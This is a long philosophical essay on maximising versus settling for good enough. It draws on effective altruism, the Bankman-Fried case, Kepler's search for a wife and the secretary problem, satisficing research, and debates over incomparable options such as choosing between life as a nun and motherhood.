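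Counting operations has the same weakness. GiveWell found that it was "plain wrong" to equate trachoma surgeries with cases of blindness prevented. Some surgeons operate as soon as a single lash touches the eye, when the patient may be in little danger of going blind. A charity that donors judge by its number of operations can therefore raise its total by treating mild cases.

Deaths and incomes are harder to manipulate than overheads, which is a good reason to prefer GiveWell's measures. But charities that want a share of nearly $1 billion a year have a strong incentive to design their work around the outcomes GiveWell counts. GiveWell admits that its weights leave out benefits such as greater autonomy. A doctor objected on its blog that they also omit parents' years of grief after a child dies. GiveWell replied that some people may have allowed for grief when they answered the survey, but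 that it is hard to know.

### Integrity

Samuel also gives integrity as a reason for dividing one's giving. In a 1973 essay, the English philosopher Bernard Williams made integrity central to the criticism of utilitarianism. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a young family, who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and develop them faster. A utilitarian, it seems, must tell him to accept. Williams replied that George has built his life partly around commitments like this one. If he has to drop them whenever doing so would produce more good overall, he becomes alienated from his own actions, because they depend on the sum of everyone's projects rather than on what he cares about.

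Samuel thinks that a donor who walks past a homeless man because her money would do more elsewhere cuts herself off from the part of her that is moved by his suffering, and that without that part she would have no reason to optimise. Chappell thinks this argument makes an emotional bias in favour of people the donor can see sound better than it is.

Williams was writing about commitments that shape a life, and a pang on the way to work isn't obviously one of them. His objection would apply fully to a woman who has run a homeless shelter for twenty years and is told to close it and send the money to a malaria charity. It seems weaker for Samuel's reader, although someone who feels the same pang every morning may be learning that she doesn't want to be a person who walks past.

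Giving can also have a purpose other than doing the most good. Robeyns describes a docter who treats people on the street and raises money online for a homeless man whom the health system has failed. Donors help him and also tell their government that this shouldn't happen in a country with decent health care. Chappell's claim that the near and the distant charity serve a single value doesn't account for this second purpose. A donor can send that message with $20, though, so it doesn't justify giving most of her money locally. *Solidarity Over Charity* goes further by proposing mutual aid as a moral alternative to effective altruism, at least for people who think they have a duty to do the most good possible.

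One reader of Chappell's post suggested that helping people nearby keeps donors caring about those far away. Suppose a woman who gives $1,000 a year to a malaria charity would lose heart and stop after five years, but would continue for ten if she gave $50 of it each year to people on the street. The malaria charity would then get $9,500 instead of $5,000, so even an optimiser should want her to divide her giving. But on this account she gives to people on the street to keep up her own motivation, and Samuel meant something different by integrity.

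### A standard for acts or a way of deciding

Defenders of maximising often answer Williams by separating a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Eugene Bales argued that utilitarianism can be a correct account of what makes acts right even if it gives people no workable way to identify the right act in advance. Because calculating takes time, and people make mistakes or bend the figures in their own favour, they may do more good by following habits and rules than by trying to maximise.

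Peter Railton applied this to personal relationships in 1984. In one of his examples, Juan and Linda are married but work in different cities. When Linda feels low one week, Juan buys an extra ticket to visit her, although he could have sent the money to Oxfam and perhaps done more good. Railton's consequentialist can accept that the trip was wrong by consequentialist standards and still want Juan to be the kind of husband who goes, because people who couldn't form such attachments would probably do less good over their lives.

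Critics reply that this concedes their practical point. Samuel was giving advice, and if people usually do better by not trying to maximise, her advice may be sound regardless of what makes acts right. Williams's further worry was that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning has "one thought too many" if he stops to consider whether morality allows him to prefer his wife. Railton answers that Juan needn't have any such thought when he buys the ticket, as long as he would change how he lives if he came to believe it was morally indefensible.

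The concession covers only decisions in which trying to maximise does harm. Choosing a charity once a year isn't obviously one of them. The donor has time, other people have already collected figures, and nobody she loves is waiting for an answer. On the street she has a few seconds and knows almost nothing about the man, so a calculation would help very little. She could reasonably follow her sympathy there and use the figures when she chooses a charity, which is close to what Chappell means by judgement informed by numbers. He and Samuel would still disagree about how much of her money she should give out of sympathy. Chappell would decide that by asking which habit of giving does the most good, and Samuel wouldn't accept that as the only test.

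### Karnofsky's warning and the Bankman-Fried fraud

In September 2022 Karnofsky warned that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists aim to maximise the good, but they can't define or measure it reliably, and they disagree about it. He thought they mostly avoided trouble because they were moderate people with ordinary scruples, and that their core ideas alone offered too little protection.

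One of his examples was honesty. Suppose 80% of a group think that doing the most good requires honesty, and 20% think it sometimes requires deceit. Outsiders can't tell which members are honest, so they will trust the whole group less, and the honest members may start to wonder what their honesty achieves. Spreading the goal of doing the most good could therefore lead people to do less good. A commenter replied that effective altruists are mostly pushed towards moderation, because they want to get on with other people and live normal lives, and that doubt about what is good gives them a reason to hedge.

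Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away most of his fortune and, according to The Bulwark's *Effective Altruism Is a Short Circuit*, had built his public profile on a commitment to effective altruism. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding customers of billions of dollars.

Bankman-Fried's fraud doesn't show that maximising makes people steal. Plenty of fraudsters have calculated only their own gain, and he told a Vox reporter after the collapse that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. If that was true, his case is weak evidence about sincere maximisers. It is a better example of Goodhart's law, because people had treated large promises to charity as a sign of good character, and such promises are easy to make.

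There is some evidence that Bankman-Fried took the theory seriously, though. In an interview earlier in 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. He was willing, with some caveats, to take it repeatedly. Each bet multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten in a row raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything survives all ten is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 800. Even if he was sincere, it is dangerous for someone who reasons this way to manage other people's savings.

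A defender of calculation can say that Bankman-Fried calculated badly, since a fraud that ruins customers and discredits a movement has terrible expected results. That is probably right, but it is easier to say after the fraud has failed. Someone deciding whether to commit fraud has to rely on her own estimate, and she may reach a different answer if she thinks she won't get caught. Chappell and Karnofsky both want people to act with integrity even when a calculation seems to favour deceit, which makes honesty a constraint on the calculation.

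## Kepler's search for a wife: when to stop looking for the best

Someone looking for a husband or wife usually meets the options one at a time, may lose one while considering another, and can be refused, whereas a donor can compare every charity on her list at once and go back to any of them next year. Vox's *The perils of trying to optimize your morality*, a version of Samuel's essay, opens with the year she spent crying over a breakup because she feared that she had lost her "optimal soulmate". Her historical example is the German astronomer Johannes Kepler, who searched for a wife as methodically as he had worked out the orbit of Mars.

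### Eleven candidates

Kepler's first wife died in 1611 and left him with children to raise. That marriage had been arranged and had not been altogether happy, so this time he meant to choose for himself. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, tells the story from a long letter Kepler wrote in October 1613. Over nearly two years, Kepler considered eleven women, looked into their virtues and dowries, negotiated with parents and listened to his friends. Krulwich (2014), in *How To Marry The Right Girl*, quotes some of his notes. The first candidate had "stinking breath", the sixth would have expected an expensive wedding, and the seventh rejected him because he kept her waiting while he finished his list.

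Samuel says that the fifth woman turned Kepler down, but he eventually married her. According to Ferguson, Kepler was strongly attracted to her, but she was an orphan with no dowry and little rank, and his friends persuaded him to propose to the fourth woman instead. The fourth refused because he had waited too long. Todd and Miller give the same account in *From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion*. In Krulwich's version, both women lost patience and withdrew, and Kepler later won the fifth one back, so Samuel may be describing her initial withdrawal.

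Kepler's story is a weaker warning against optimising than Samuel makes it. Because he was so thorough, Kepler spent two years searching and lost at least two women he liked, but he still married the woman he wanted. The marriage seems to have been happy, and the couple had seven children.

### The secretary problem

Kepler's search resembles a mathematical puzzle called the marriage problem or, more often, the secretary problem. It spread by word of mouth in the 1950s and appeared in print in 1960, in Martin Gardner's column in Scientific American. A known number of candidates arrive in random order. The chooser can rank those she has met, without ties, but knows nothing about the rest. She must accept or reject each one on the spot, can't return to anyone she has rejected, and wins only if she picks the best of them all.

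She should never accept anyone who isn't the best so far, because that person can't be the best overall. With eleven candidates, the best of the first j is the best of all eleven with probability j/11, so accepting a front-runner becomes safer as the search goes on, while waiting becomes riskier because fewer candidates remain. She should therefore pass over the first k candidates, for some number k, and then accept the first who is better than everyone before them.

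To find k, suppose the best candidate is in position j, which has a probability of 1/11. If j is greater than k, she will reach that candidate only if nobody between k and j tempted her to stop. That happens when the best of the first j − 1 was among the k she passed over, which has a probability of k/(j − 1). Adding up the positions gives

chance of getting the best = (k/11) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/10)

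| Candidates passed over | Chance of getting the best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 26.6% |
| 2 | 35.1% |
| 3 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 39.8% |
| 5 | 38.4% |
| 6 | 35.2% |

The best rule is to pass over the first four candidates. If the fourth is the best so far, accepting her succeeds with probability 4/11, or 36%, which is less than the 39.8% chance from carrying on. By the fifth candidate, accepting the best so far has a 5/11, or 45%, chance of success, compared with 38.4% from carrying on. For a long list of n candidates, the formula is close to −x ln x, where x is k/n. This is largest when x is 1/e, or about 37%, which is also the chance of success at that point.

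If Kepler preferred the fifth woman to the first four, then under the rule he would have proposed to her at once and skipped the last six. This is a coincidence, and one marriage is too little evidence to test the rule.

Even someone who follows the rule perfectly will miss the best candidate three times in five. If the best candidate is in the opening group, nobody later will beat her, so you will reject everyone until the end and have to take whoever comes last. This is worse than the outcome Krulwich describes, in which you are stuck with the second best. With eleven candidates it happens 36% of the time, and the last one then ranks between sixth and seventh on average. A rule that will probably miss the best person is little comfort to someone who, like Samuel, can't bear to have missed them.

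### Where courtship differs

The rule looks so reckless because it treats the second-best wife as no better than the worst. A letter in American Scientist (2009) suggested that many people would rather get the best result on average. To do that, Kepler would pass over the first three women and accept the fourth, fifth or sixth only if she was the best so far. At the seventh and eighth he would also take the second best so far, at the ninth anyone in the top three so far, and at the tenth anyone in the top five. This rule gives the best possible average rank, 2.6, compared with 3.4 under the original rule, which instead maximises his chance of marrying the best woman.

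Other assumptions of the puzzle don't fit Kepler's search either. He could have gone on after the eleventh woman, so the number of candidates wasn't fixed. He went back to the fourth, which the puzzle's rules don't allow, and she refused. He had been married before, so he knew something about what to expect. The puzzle also assumes a single ranking, but he and his friends ranked the fourth and fifth women differently.

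Mathematicians have repaired most of these faults. Ferguson lists papers that allow a return to earlier candidates, an unknown number of them, or a cost for each interview. But as Todd and Miller point out, most search models ignore the fact that a potential spouse is also choosing. In their simulations of mutual choice, the 37% rule did very badly for everyone except the most sought-after people. Others did better with a simple rule that raised or lowered their standards according to the offers and rejections they received early on. Kepler, by then imperial mathematician, could take his time because he was a desirable match.

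### Satisficing

The American economist and psychologist Herbert Simon doubted that people solve such problems. In the 1950s he argued that people satisfice, meaning that they take the first option that is good enough. A person starts with a standard based on experience, raises it if good options are easy to find and lowers it if they aren't. The Jakarta Post's *Don't date a perfectionist, they won't settle for you* (2019) repeats the usual reason for doing this, that nobody gains by spending the time to compare every product on the market.

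Many economists reply that this is optimising with the cost of searching included. Imagine a woman who scores possible partners from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Each further search costs her 2 points' worth of time and trouble, and she can return to anyone she has met. If the best so far scores R, the next will beat that with probability (100 − R)/100, and by (100 − R)/2 on average, so one more search gains her

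(100 − R)²/200

At R = 80 this equals 2, so she should stop as soon as somebody scores 80 or more. If each search takes 8 points off her result, she should stop at 60. Economists call this threshold a reservation price. An observer couldn't tell her apart from someone who had decided that 80 was good enough.

But she could calculate 80 only because she knew how the scores were spread and what each search cost. Finding that out also takes time, and deciding how much time to spend on it would require another calculation, and so on. Simon's satisficer avoids this regress by starting from a rough standard and correcting it as she goes. An economist can still say that a good satisficer behaves as if she had solved the problem, and that is how one would judge her standard. So optimising can explain why satisficing works without describing what the satisficer does. Chappell applied the same distinction,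 between a criterion and a decision procedure, to charity.

The two ideas lead to different choices when a better option takes no extra effort. The woman who stopped at a suitor she rated 80 to save trouble would switch to a 90 if he were just as easy to choose, but someone who thinks 80 is enough in itself might not.

### Is good enough ever right?

The philosopher Michael Slote defended that attitude in the 1980s. In one of his examples, a family's car breaks down outside a hotel late at night. They can't afford a room, so the manager lets them stay in a cabin for free. He picks the first one he finds on the list that is large enough and in good repair, without checking whether a better one is empty. Slote thinks the manager has done nothing wrong, and may even have done more than he had to.

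An optimiser can explain this case by taking the manager's time into account. Slote's other example is harder to explain that way. Someone who has had a good lunch turns down an afternoon snack. She would enjoy it, it's free, and she isn't worried about her weight, but she is content as she is. Slote sees her as moderate, not irrational. An economist will probably say that she didn't really want the snack. That would defend the theory that people optimise by assuming that whatever she does is what she most wants.

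Settling for a good-enough outcome is harder to defend when other people's welfare is at stake. In a 2006 article, the philosopher Ben Bradley argued that a theory that permits any good-enough outcome also permits people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose twelve people are on a sinking boat, and the outcome counts as good enough if ten survive. A lifeboat is on its way to pick up all twelve. A woman on shore radios the crew to turn back after ten, although she would lose nothing by letting them finish. The theory permits this because ten people survive.

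Slote's manager doesn't do this; he only declines to look further. A defender could forbid people to make things worse, or could allow them to settle for less only when doing more would be a burden. Chappell took the second route in 2019, proposing to measure "good enough" by effort instead of results. On his view, a person must exert a certain amount of willpower and do the most good she can with it. The woman on shore fails this test, since leaving the radio alone takes no effort. The hotel manager may pass if he is worn out at midnight. This answers Bradley's objection, but only by requiring people to maximise within a limit on effort.

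Bradley's objection is much weaker when applied to a man choosing a wife. If Kepler settles for someone good enough, he is the main person who might lose out. But when a donor settles for a good-enough charity, the loss falls on other people, such as someone who gets malaria that a better charity would have prevented. Samuel's advice to stop searching for the best therefore seems safer when she is choosing a partner than when she is choosing a charity.

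### Are maximisers unhappy?

In 2002 the psychologist Barry Schwartz and five colleagues published a scale meant to measure how much people seek the best option rather than settle for one that is good enough. People agree or disagree with 13 statements. One is that they treat relationships like clothing and expect to try on a lot before finding the perfect fit. Another is that they find it really difficult to choose a video to rent. People with high scores, whom Schwartz calls maximisers, tended to be less happy, less satisfied with their lives, more depressed and more prone to regret than those with low scores, whom he calls satisficers.

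Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz then followed 548 students from 11 American universities as they looked for their first jobs. In results published in 2006, those who scored above the median found jobs that paid about $44,500 a year, compared with $37,100 for the rest. But they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search. They had applied for more positions, compared themselves more with other students and wished more often for options they didn't have.

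The study doesn't show that maximising made these students unhappy, because anxious students may both search harder and enjoy their jobs less. Nor does it show that they chose badly, since an extra $7,400 a year may be worth some disappointment. Whether a student chose well depends on her goal, and salary was the wrong thing to maximise if she wanted to be happy.

Later researchers questioned the scale because a statement about struggling to choose a video measures indecision, which is unpleasant whatever one is trying to achieve. In 2008 Dalia Diab, Michael Gillespie and Scott Highhouse wrote a new scale that concentrated on wanting the best, and gave people both. People who scored high on the original tended to be dissatisfied, as Schwartz had found, but people who scored high on the new one did not. Schwartz later accepted part of this criticism. In 2016 he and Nathan Cheek separated the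 goal of getting the best from the strategy of searching through every alternative. Samuel may be miserable more because she searches and second-guesses than because she has high standards, in which case she could keep the standards.

Research on marriage is similarly mixed. The Jakarta Post's columnist advised satisficers to "run for the hills" if a maximiser pursues them. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes two studies of a related question, with 113 newly married couples in Texas and 120 in Florida. Maximisers were not necessarily less satisfied with their marriages than satisficers. But maximising husbands were happier if their wives were more attractive, as judged from photographs, and maximising wives were happier if their husbands had higher status or income. Satisficers' happiness depended much less on these traits.

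This should worry a maximiser's spouse more than the maximiser. Looks fade and people lose their jobs. If a husband's contentment depends on his wife's looks, she has reason to wonder how he will feel in twenty years, even if he is delighted now.

### Trusting someone who calculates

Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand tested a related worry in 2016, in experiments with small sums of money. One player could help another at a cost to himself. He could find out the exact cost before deciding, or help without looking. A third player then decided how much money to entrust to him, knowing that he could keep it all. Players who had helped without looking were entrusted with more money and also gave more back, so the trust was partly justified.

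The same year, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found that people put more trust in someone who refuses to kill one person to save five than in someone who would do it. Participants also entrusted more money to the person who refused.

This matters in a marriage because each partner gives up other chances, and both lose a great deal if one of them leaves. If a man chose his wife because she had the highest score, the same reasoning gives him grounds to leave her when he meets someone with a higher one. He could include the pain of divorce in the calculation, but she would rather he didn't calculate whether to stay at all. An optimiser who values trust therefore has a reason to actually stop calculating, rather than just pretend to, because a pretence may not last through the first serious illness.

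Players in Jordan's experiment were more likely to help without looking when others could see whether they had looked. For some of them, not calculating was a way to earn trust. The signal still had some value, because players who helped without looking were more trustworthy on average. But the chance to earn trust gives people a reason to appear spontaneous whether or not they are, and a few rounds of a game between strangers can't show how well a husband or wife would tell the difference.

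The experiment also doesn't suggest that people should never calculate about each other, because the players were only deciding whether to help with a small problem. Someone who marries without any thought about money or children isn't obviously more trustworthy than someone who considers them. When people calculate probably matters more than whether they do. Most wives would mind if Kepler kept updating his list after he proposed, but few would mind that he had made one beforehand.

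### Value capture

Value capture is Nguyen's term for taking a metric as one's own goal. It happens to academics who count citations, and to people who buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring about the step count.

This differs from Goodhart's law, under which the measure stops tracking what people want. Somebody whose values have been captured no longer wants what she used to want, so she may not notice anything has gone wrong. A woman might join a dating app because she wants to marry. The app shows her how many men have liked her profile, and she changes her photographs to raise the number and enjoys watching it go up. After a year, hundreds of men have liked her profile, but she hasn't been on a second date.

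Nguyen thinks simple measures are tempting because they save people the work of deciding what matters, and because everyone understands them. But someone who designs a measure for millions of people can't tailor it to any one of them. A person who adopts it lets someone else set her values, and misses the chance to adjust them as she learns what suits her.

Kepler's friends made a milder version of this mistake on his behalf. They preferred the fourth woman because she had higher rank and a larger dowry, which were easy to compare. The qualities he saw in the fifth were harder to show them. He gave in to their ranking once, and was lucky that the fourth woman refused.

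A defender of optimising can rightly answer that the measure was at fault, and that Kepler should have maximised what he cared about. But people find it easier to maximise something they can count, so the habit of maximising may push them towards a countable substitute. Satisficing, or stopping at good enough, doesn't prevent this. Somebody who stops walking each day at exactly 10,000 steps may still have given up swimming, which she loved, because her step counter didn't record it.

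## Nun or mother: options with no common measure

The secretary problem assumes that the chooser can rank everyone she has met. In Vox, Samuel gives an example where even ranking looks impossible. A woman wants to be both a nun and a mother, and Samuel thinks she can't work out which is better because no single measure covers both lives. Most women with both wishes have to give one up, though a few have managed one after the other. In 1631 Marie Guyart, a French widow, entered a convent in Tours, leaving her eleven-year-old son behind.

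### What a missing measure rules out

Samuel may mean that devotion and family life share no unit. That is true, but people often choose between such things. As the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) points out in *Reason and Justice*, someone who loves bananas and hates apples will take the banana without worrying about a unit to measure them in, since she only needs to rank them.

The missing unit starts to matter when the results are uncertain. Suppose the woman would most like to be a nun, then a mother, and would hate to be neither. If she enters the convent, there is a 40% chance that it will send her away when she is too old to have children. Whether she should risk it depends on how much she prefers the convent to motherhood, compared with how much she prefers motherhood to neither, and her ranking doesn't contain that information.

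Samuel may instead mean that neither life is better and that they aren't equally good. Many philosophers call such options incomparable, not just incommensurable, though others treat the two words as synonyms. Or she may mean only that the lives are very hard to compare, like the hiker's two peaks. Only incomparability would stop an optimiser who knew all the facts.

The woman will probably regret the life she gives up, but regret doesn't show that the lives are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains this with ice cream, following the philosopher James Griffin. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate, because more vanilla can't replace it.

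She also has to know what she is comparing the lives for. The convent is better if she wants silence, and motherhood is better if she wants grandchildren. Samuel's example is hard because the woman wants to know which life is better overall.

### A slightly better convent

The main argument that some options are neither better, worse nor equal is the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, gave a well-known version in 1986, about someone who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Applied to the woman's choice, it has four steps:

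1. Neither the convent nor motherhood is better than the other.
2. The same convent with a nicer garden would be slightly better than the convent as it is.
3. The convent with the nicer garden would still not be better than motherhood.
4. If the original convent and motherhood were exactly equal, anything better than the convent would also be better than motherhood. So they aren't equal.

The reasoning in the fourth step is the same as for weight. If two suitcases weigh exactly the same, adding a sock to one makes it the heavier, so if adding the sock doesn't make it heavier than the other, they can't have weighed the same.

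But a traveller who compares the two suitcases by lifting them won't notice the sock either. She may judge, both before and after adding it, that neither is heavier, even though one was heavier all along. The argument therefore depends on the woman being confident that neither life is better, not just unable to tell which is.

### Four explanations

The small-improvement argument fails at the first step if the woman simply doesn't know which life is better. That explanation is plausible for someone who has been neither a nun nor a mother, but less so when more information doesn't seem to help. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. A scholar could learn everything about both men and still have no idea what further fact would settle the question.

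Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, and he thought that some relationships depend on people refusing to compare them with other goods. Suppose a stranger offers a man a large sum to leave his wife for a month. Most husbands would be insulted. In Raz's view, a person who is willing to put a price on companionship has chosen a kind of life that may be good in other ways but has no room for companionship of that sort. He doesn't say that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Similarly, a nun who could name a salary for which she would leave the convent probably has a weak vocation. But a nun who refuses to compare the convent with money can still compare it with motherhood, which people don't exchange for money either.

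Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and she thinks Raz overlooked it. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would have to call two equally good things incomparable. According to Chang, philosophers who recognise only better, worse and equal may be making the same mistake.

She uses a chain of small improvements to show that options on a par are comparable. She starts with a convent so cold and cruel that motherhood is clearly better, then improves it in small steps, such as adding a blanket, until it becomes the convent the woman has in mind. Motherhood is comparable with the terrible convent, and it seems that no such small step could make two comparable lives incomparable. So motherhood must be comparable with the good convent too.

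Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's chain of blankets resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but removing grains one by one eventually leaves a single grain. If "comparable" is vague in the way "heap" is, the chain proves nothing. Chang had anticipated this objection and argued that her cases aren't borderline, but Elson thinks her defence fails.

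The philosopher John Broome thinks vagueness fully explains why some options seem to have no common measure. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange and some definitely aren't. For the colours in between, there is no definite answer, but we don't conclude that they stand in some new relation to the orange. Broome thinks "better" works the same way. The word can be made precise in several acceptable ways, and becoming a nun is better on some of them while becoming a mother is better on others.

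Broome once argued more ambitiously that vagueness rules out options that are definitely neither better than, worse than nor equal to each other. He relied on the principle that if Ann definitely isn't better than Bea, but it is unclear whether Bea is better than Ann, then Bea is ahead and so must be better. Elson found a counterexample. He likes to spend his holidays in large countries, but beyond that doesn't care how large they are. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland definitely isn't a better choice than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Broome accepts that the principle isn't universally true,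 though he considers the example contrived and still thinks vagueness is the best explanation.

| Explanation | Is one life better, or are they equal? | What the woman may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes, but she can't tell which holds | The better life, if she can find out which it is |
| Vagueness | There is no definite answer | No definite answer |
| Parity | No, but they are still comparable | Either |
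| Incomparability | No, and they aren't comparable | Either, according to Raz; for Chang, no choice would be justified |

Vagueness seems to need the fewest new assumptions of these explanations, since everybody already accepts that words like "bald" have borderline cases. It also explains why a nicer garden doesn't settle the matter but a much better convent would. However, it may not satisfy someone who feels she is facing two quite different lives, and not a borderline case of anything.

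### Choosing without a complete ranking

Optimisation requires a best option, but Sen thinks people can reason well without one. He calls an option maximal if nothing available is better. Every best option is maximal, but if the woman can't rank the convent against motherhood and prefers both to everything else, she has two maximal options and no best one. Choosing a maximal option also differs from satisficing, because she never takes an option when she knows a better one is available.

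Sen's own example is a man, Ashraf, who learns that terrorists plan to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people somewhere else. He can stop only one of the attacks. Sen thinks that Ashraf could reason as carefully as possible and still be unable to judge one attack worse than the other, or the two equally bad. A reader who is sure that the thousand lives come first can imagine a smaller number that leaves her unsure. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs. He may be sure, for example, that losing Nineveh would be less bad than losing the whole of Iraq.

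A person doesn't need a complete ranking before choosing. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better. Either haystack is better than starving, so both are maximal, and the donkey should eat one. Sen (1997) stressed in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. The woman is in that position, because if she is still undecided at fifty, she will almost certainly not have a child.

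Numbers can express an incomplete ranking. Suppose the woman scores each life from 0 to 10 on devotion and on family. The convent gets 8 for devotion and 2 for family, motherhood gets 3 and 7, and staying in an office job she dislikes gets 2 and 1. She can't say exactly how much devotion should count, but she is sure that its weight, w, lies between 0.3 and 0.7, with the remaining 1 − w going to family. The convent then scores 8w + 2(1 − w).

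| Weight on devotion | Convent (8, 2) | Motherhood (3, 7) | Office job (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 |

The convent scores higher if the weight is above 0.5, and motherhood does if it is below. Both score higher than the office job at every weight, so she can rule that job out without deciding anything more about her values.

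The table also reproduces the small-improvement argument. If a nicer garden raises the convent's devotion score to 8.5, the convent now wins at a weight of 0.5, but motherhood still wins at 0.3. A bigger change can settle the choice. If the convent let her live near her nieces and its family score rose to 5, it would beat motherhood at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7.

The less sure she is about the weight, the fewer options this method rules out. If she allowed any weight from 0 to 1, she could rule out very little, like the boy at the market stall with his apples and oranges.

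Maximality may also allow too much. Suppose a job at a convent school would give her some of each good and scores (5, 4). It beats the convent at a weight of 0.3, by 4.3 to 3.8, and it beats motherhood at 0.7, by 4.7 to 4.2. Neither life is better than it at every weight, so it is maximal. But at every weight, at least one of the two lives beats it. The philosopher Isaac Levi would exclude it, because he allowed only options that are best on at least one acceptable weighting of the goods. That seems right if the scores are right. If she is still drawn to the school, she may value having some of both goods, which adding up two separate scores leaves out.

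Calculation can sometimes rank gambles between two lives even when it can't rank the lives themselves. Suppose the woman decides to toss a coin and can do it in two ways. In the first, heads means the convent, tails means motherhood, and a friend gives her $100 either way. In the second, heads means motherhood, tails means the convent, and there is no gift. However the coin lands, she can't say that the first way has turned out better, because $100 isn't enough to settle the choice between the two lives. But before the toss, both ways give her the same chance of each life, and the first also gives her $100. The philosopher Caspar Hare, who introduced this kind of problem in 2010, thinks she should choose the first. In this example, it has the higher expected value whatever weights are used, as long as $100 is worth something to her.

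### Worse off after two reasonable choices

Someone who may choose either of two unranked options can end up worse off if she chooses more than once. Suppose the convent that scores (8, 2) offers the woman a place in spring, and she turns it down because she means to start a family. In autumn, before she is pregnant, a stricter convent offers her a place. Its life scores (7, 2), which she can't rank against motherhood either, so she accepts. Neither choice looked wrong, but she has ended up in a worse convent than the one she turned down. If she then pays to transfer to the first convent, she has the place she was offered in spring but less money, and she could repeat the cycle.

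Broome illustrates the same problem with a student Jean-Paul Sartre wrote about, who had to choose in wartime France between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe journey to stay with his mother. The next day only a more dangerous journey is available, and he takes it.

A person with a complete ranking can also suffer such a loss by changing her mind. If the woman gave devotion a weight of 0.4 in spring and 0.6 in autumn, she would make the same two choices, and she may have changed the weight because she learned something in between. Such losses therefore don't prove that a rational person must have a complete ranking, though some economists and philosophers treat them as proof.

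She can't justify both choices unless she changed her mind between them. Turning down the first convent was right only if the weight on devotion was 0.5 or less, and accepting the second was right only if it was about 0.56 or more. She can avoid the loss without knowing her exact weights by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. But she would then be guided by a choice that she may have made by tossing a coin, and it isn't obvious why that choice should bind her.

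Broome thinks she may reverse her earlier choice if she disowns it, but that she is in a puzzling condition if she endorses both choices at once. Vagueness makes it easier to see what went wrong in the student's case. The more dangerous the journey, the stronger the case for staying, even if neither option is ever definitely better. However one makes "better" precise, at least one of his two choices was a mistake.

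Chang gives the first choice more importance. She thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one and so create a new reason to stick to it. A woman who commits herself to having a family then has a new reason to refuse the second convent. But Chang accepts that people can also drift into an option without committing themselves. They would not have this new reason.

A simpler reply is that people can't live either life by constantly switching between the two. A woman who joins and leaves a convent every year gets little of what makes a nun's life worth choosing, so the scores she gave that life no longer apply.

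### Choices that change the chooser

The table works only if the woman can score each life in advance. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for some choices. Her main example is having a first child. A woman who has never had a child can't know what it will be like for her, just as nobody can know the taste of a durian before trying one. So she can't assign the experience the value she would need to calculate an expected value. Having a child may also change what she cares about, so she would have to either ignore the values she will have when she lives with the result or let them override her present ones, even though she doesn't hold them yet.

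The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has argued that someone deciding whether to have a child can rely on what she hears from others who know what it's like. People already do this when deciding whether to have an operation they have never had. Paul answers that parents differ, and that this woman can't tell from an average how she would respond. Those differences are a reason to be uncertain, but decision theorists have methods for dealing with uncertainty, and even a wide range of possible values can be enough to rule out some options.

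The reports are also weak evidence because they come from people whom the experience has already changed. Harman herself had warned in 2009 against concluding that a choice is right because one will be glad of it later. A teenager who has a baby may love the child and be glad she had it, but it doesn't follow that she was right to have it at that age. Nuns who have stayed in a convent for forty years may be similarly glad, and the ones who left are harder to find.

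In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew responds to the problem of changing values by proposing that a person should take a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose the woman now scores motherhood at 4 and the convent at 6, but expects to score her life at 9 as a mother and 8 as a nun. If her present and future selves count equally, motherhood gets 6.5 and the convent gets 7. If her present self counts for only a quarter, motherhood gets 7.75 and the convent 7.5. Motherhood scores higher only when her present self's weight is below one third.

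This shows that changing values don't make calculation impossible. But she must decide how much weight to give the preferences of a person she hasn't become, and assume that a 9 from her as a mother means the same as a 9 from her as a nun. Neither number comes from her present preferences, which the calculation was supposed to be based on.

Paul suggests that people ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This is a sensible question for someone choosing between having a child and going on as before. It helps Samuel's woman much less, because either option would bring that kind of discovery.

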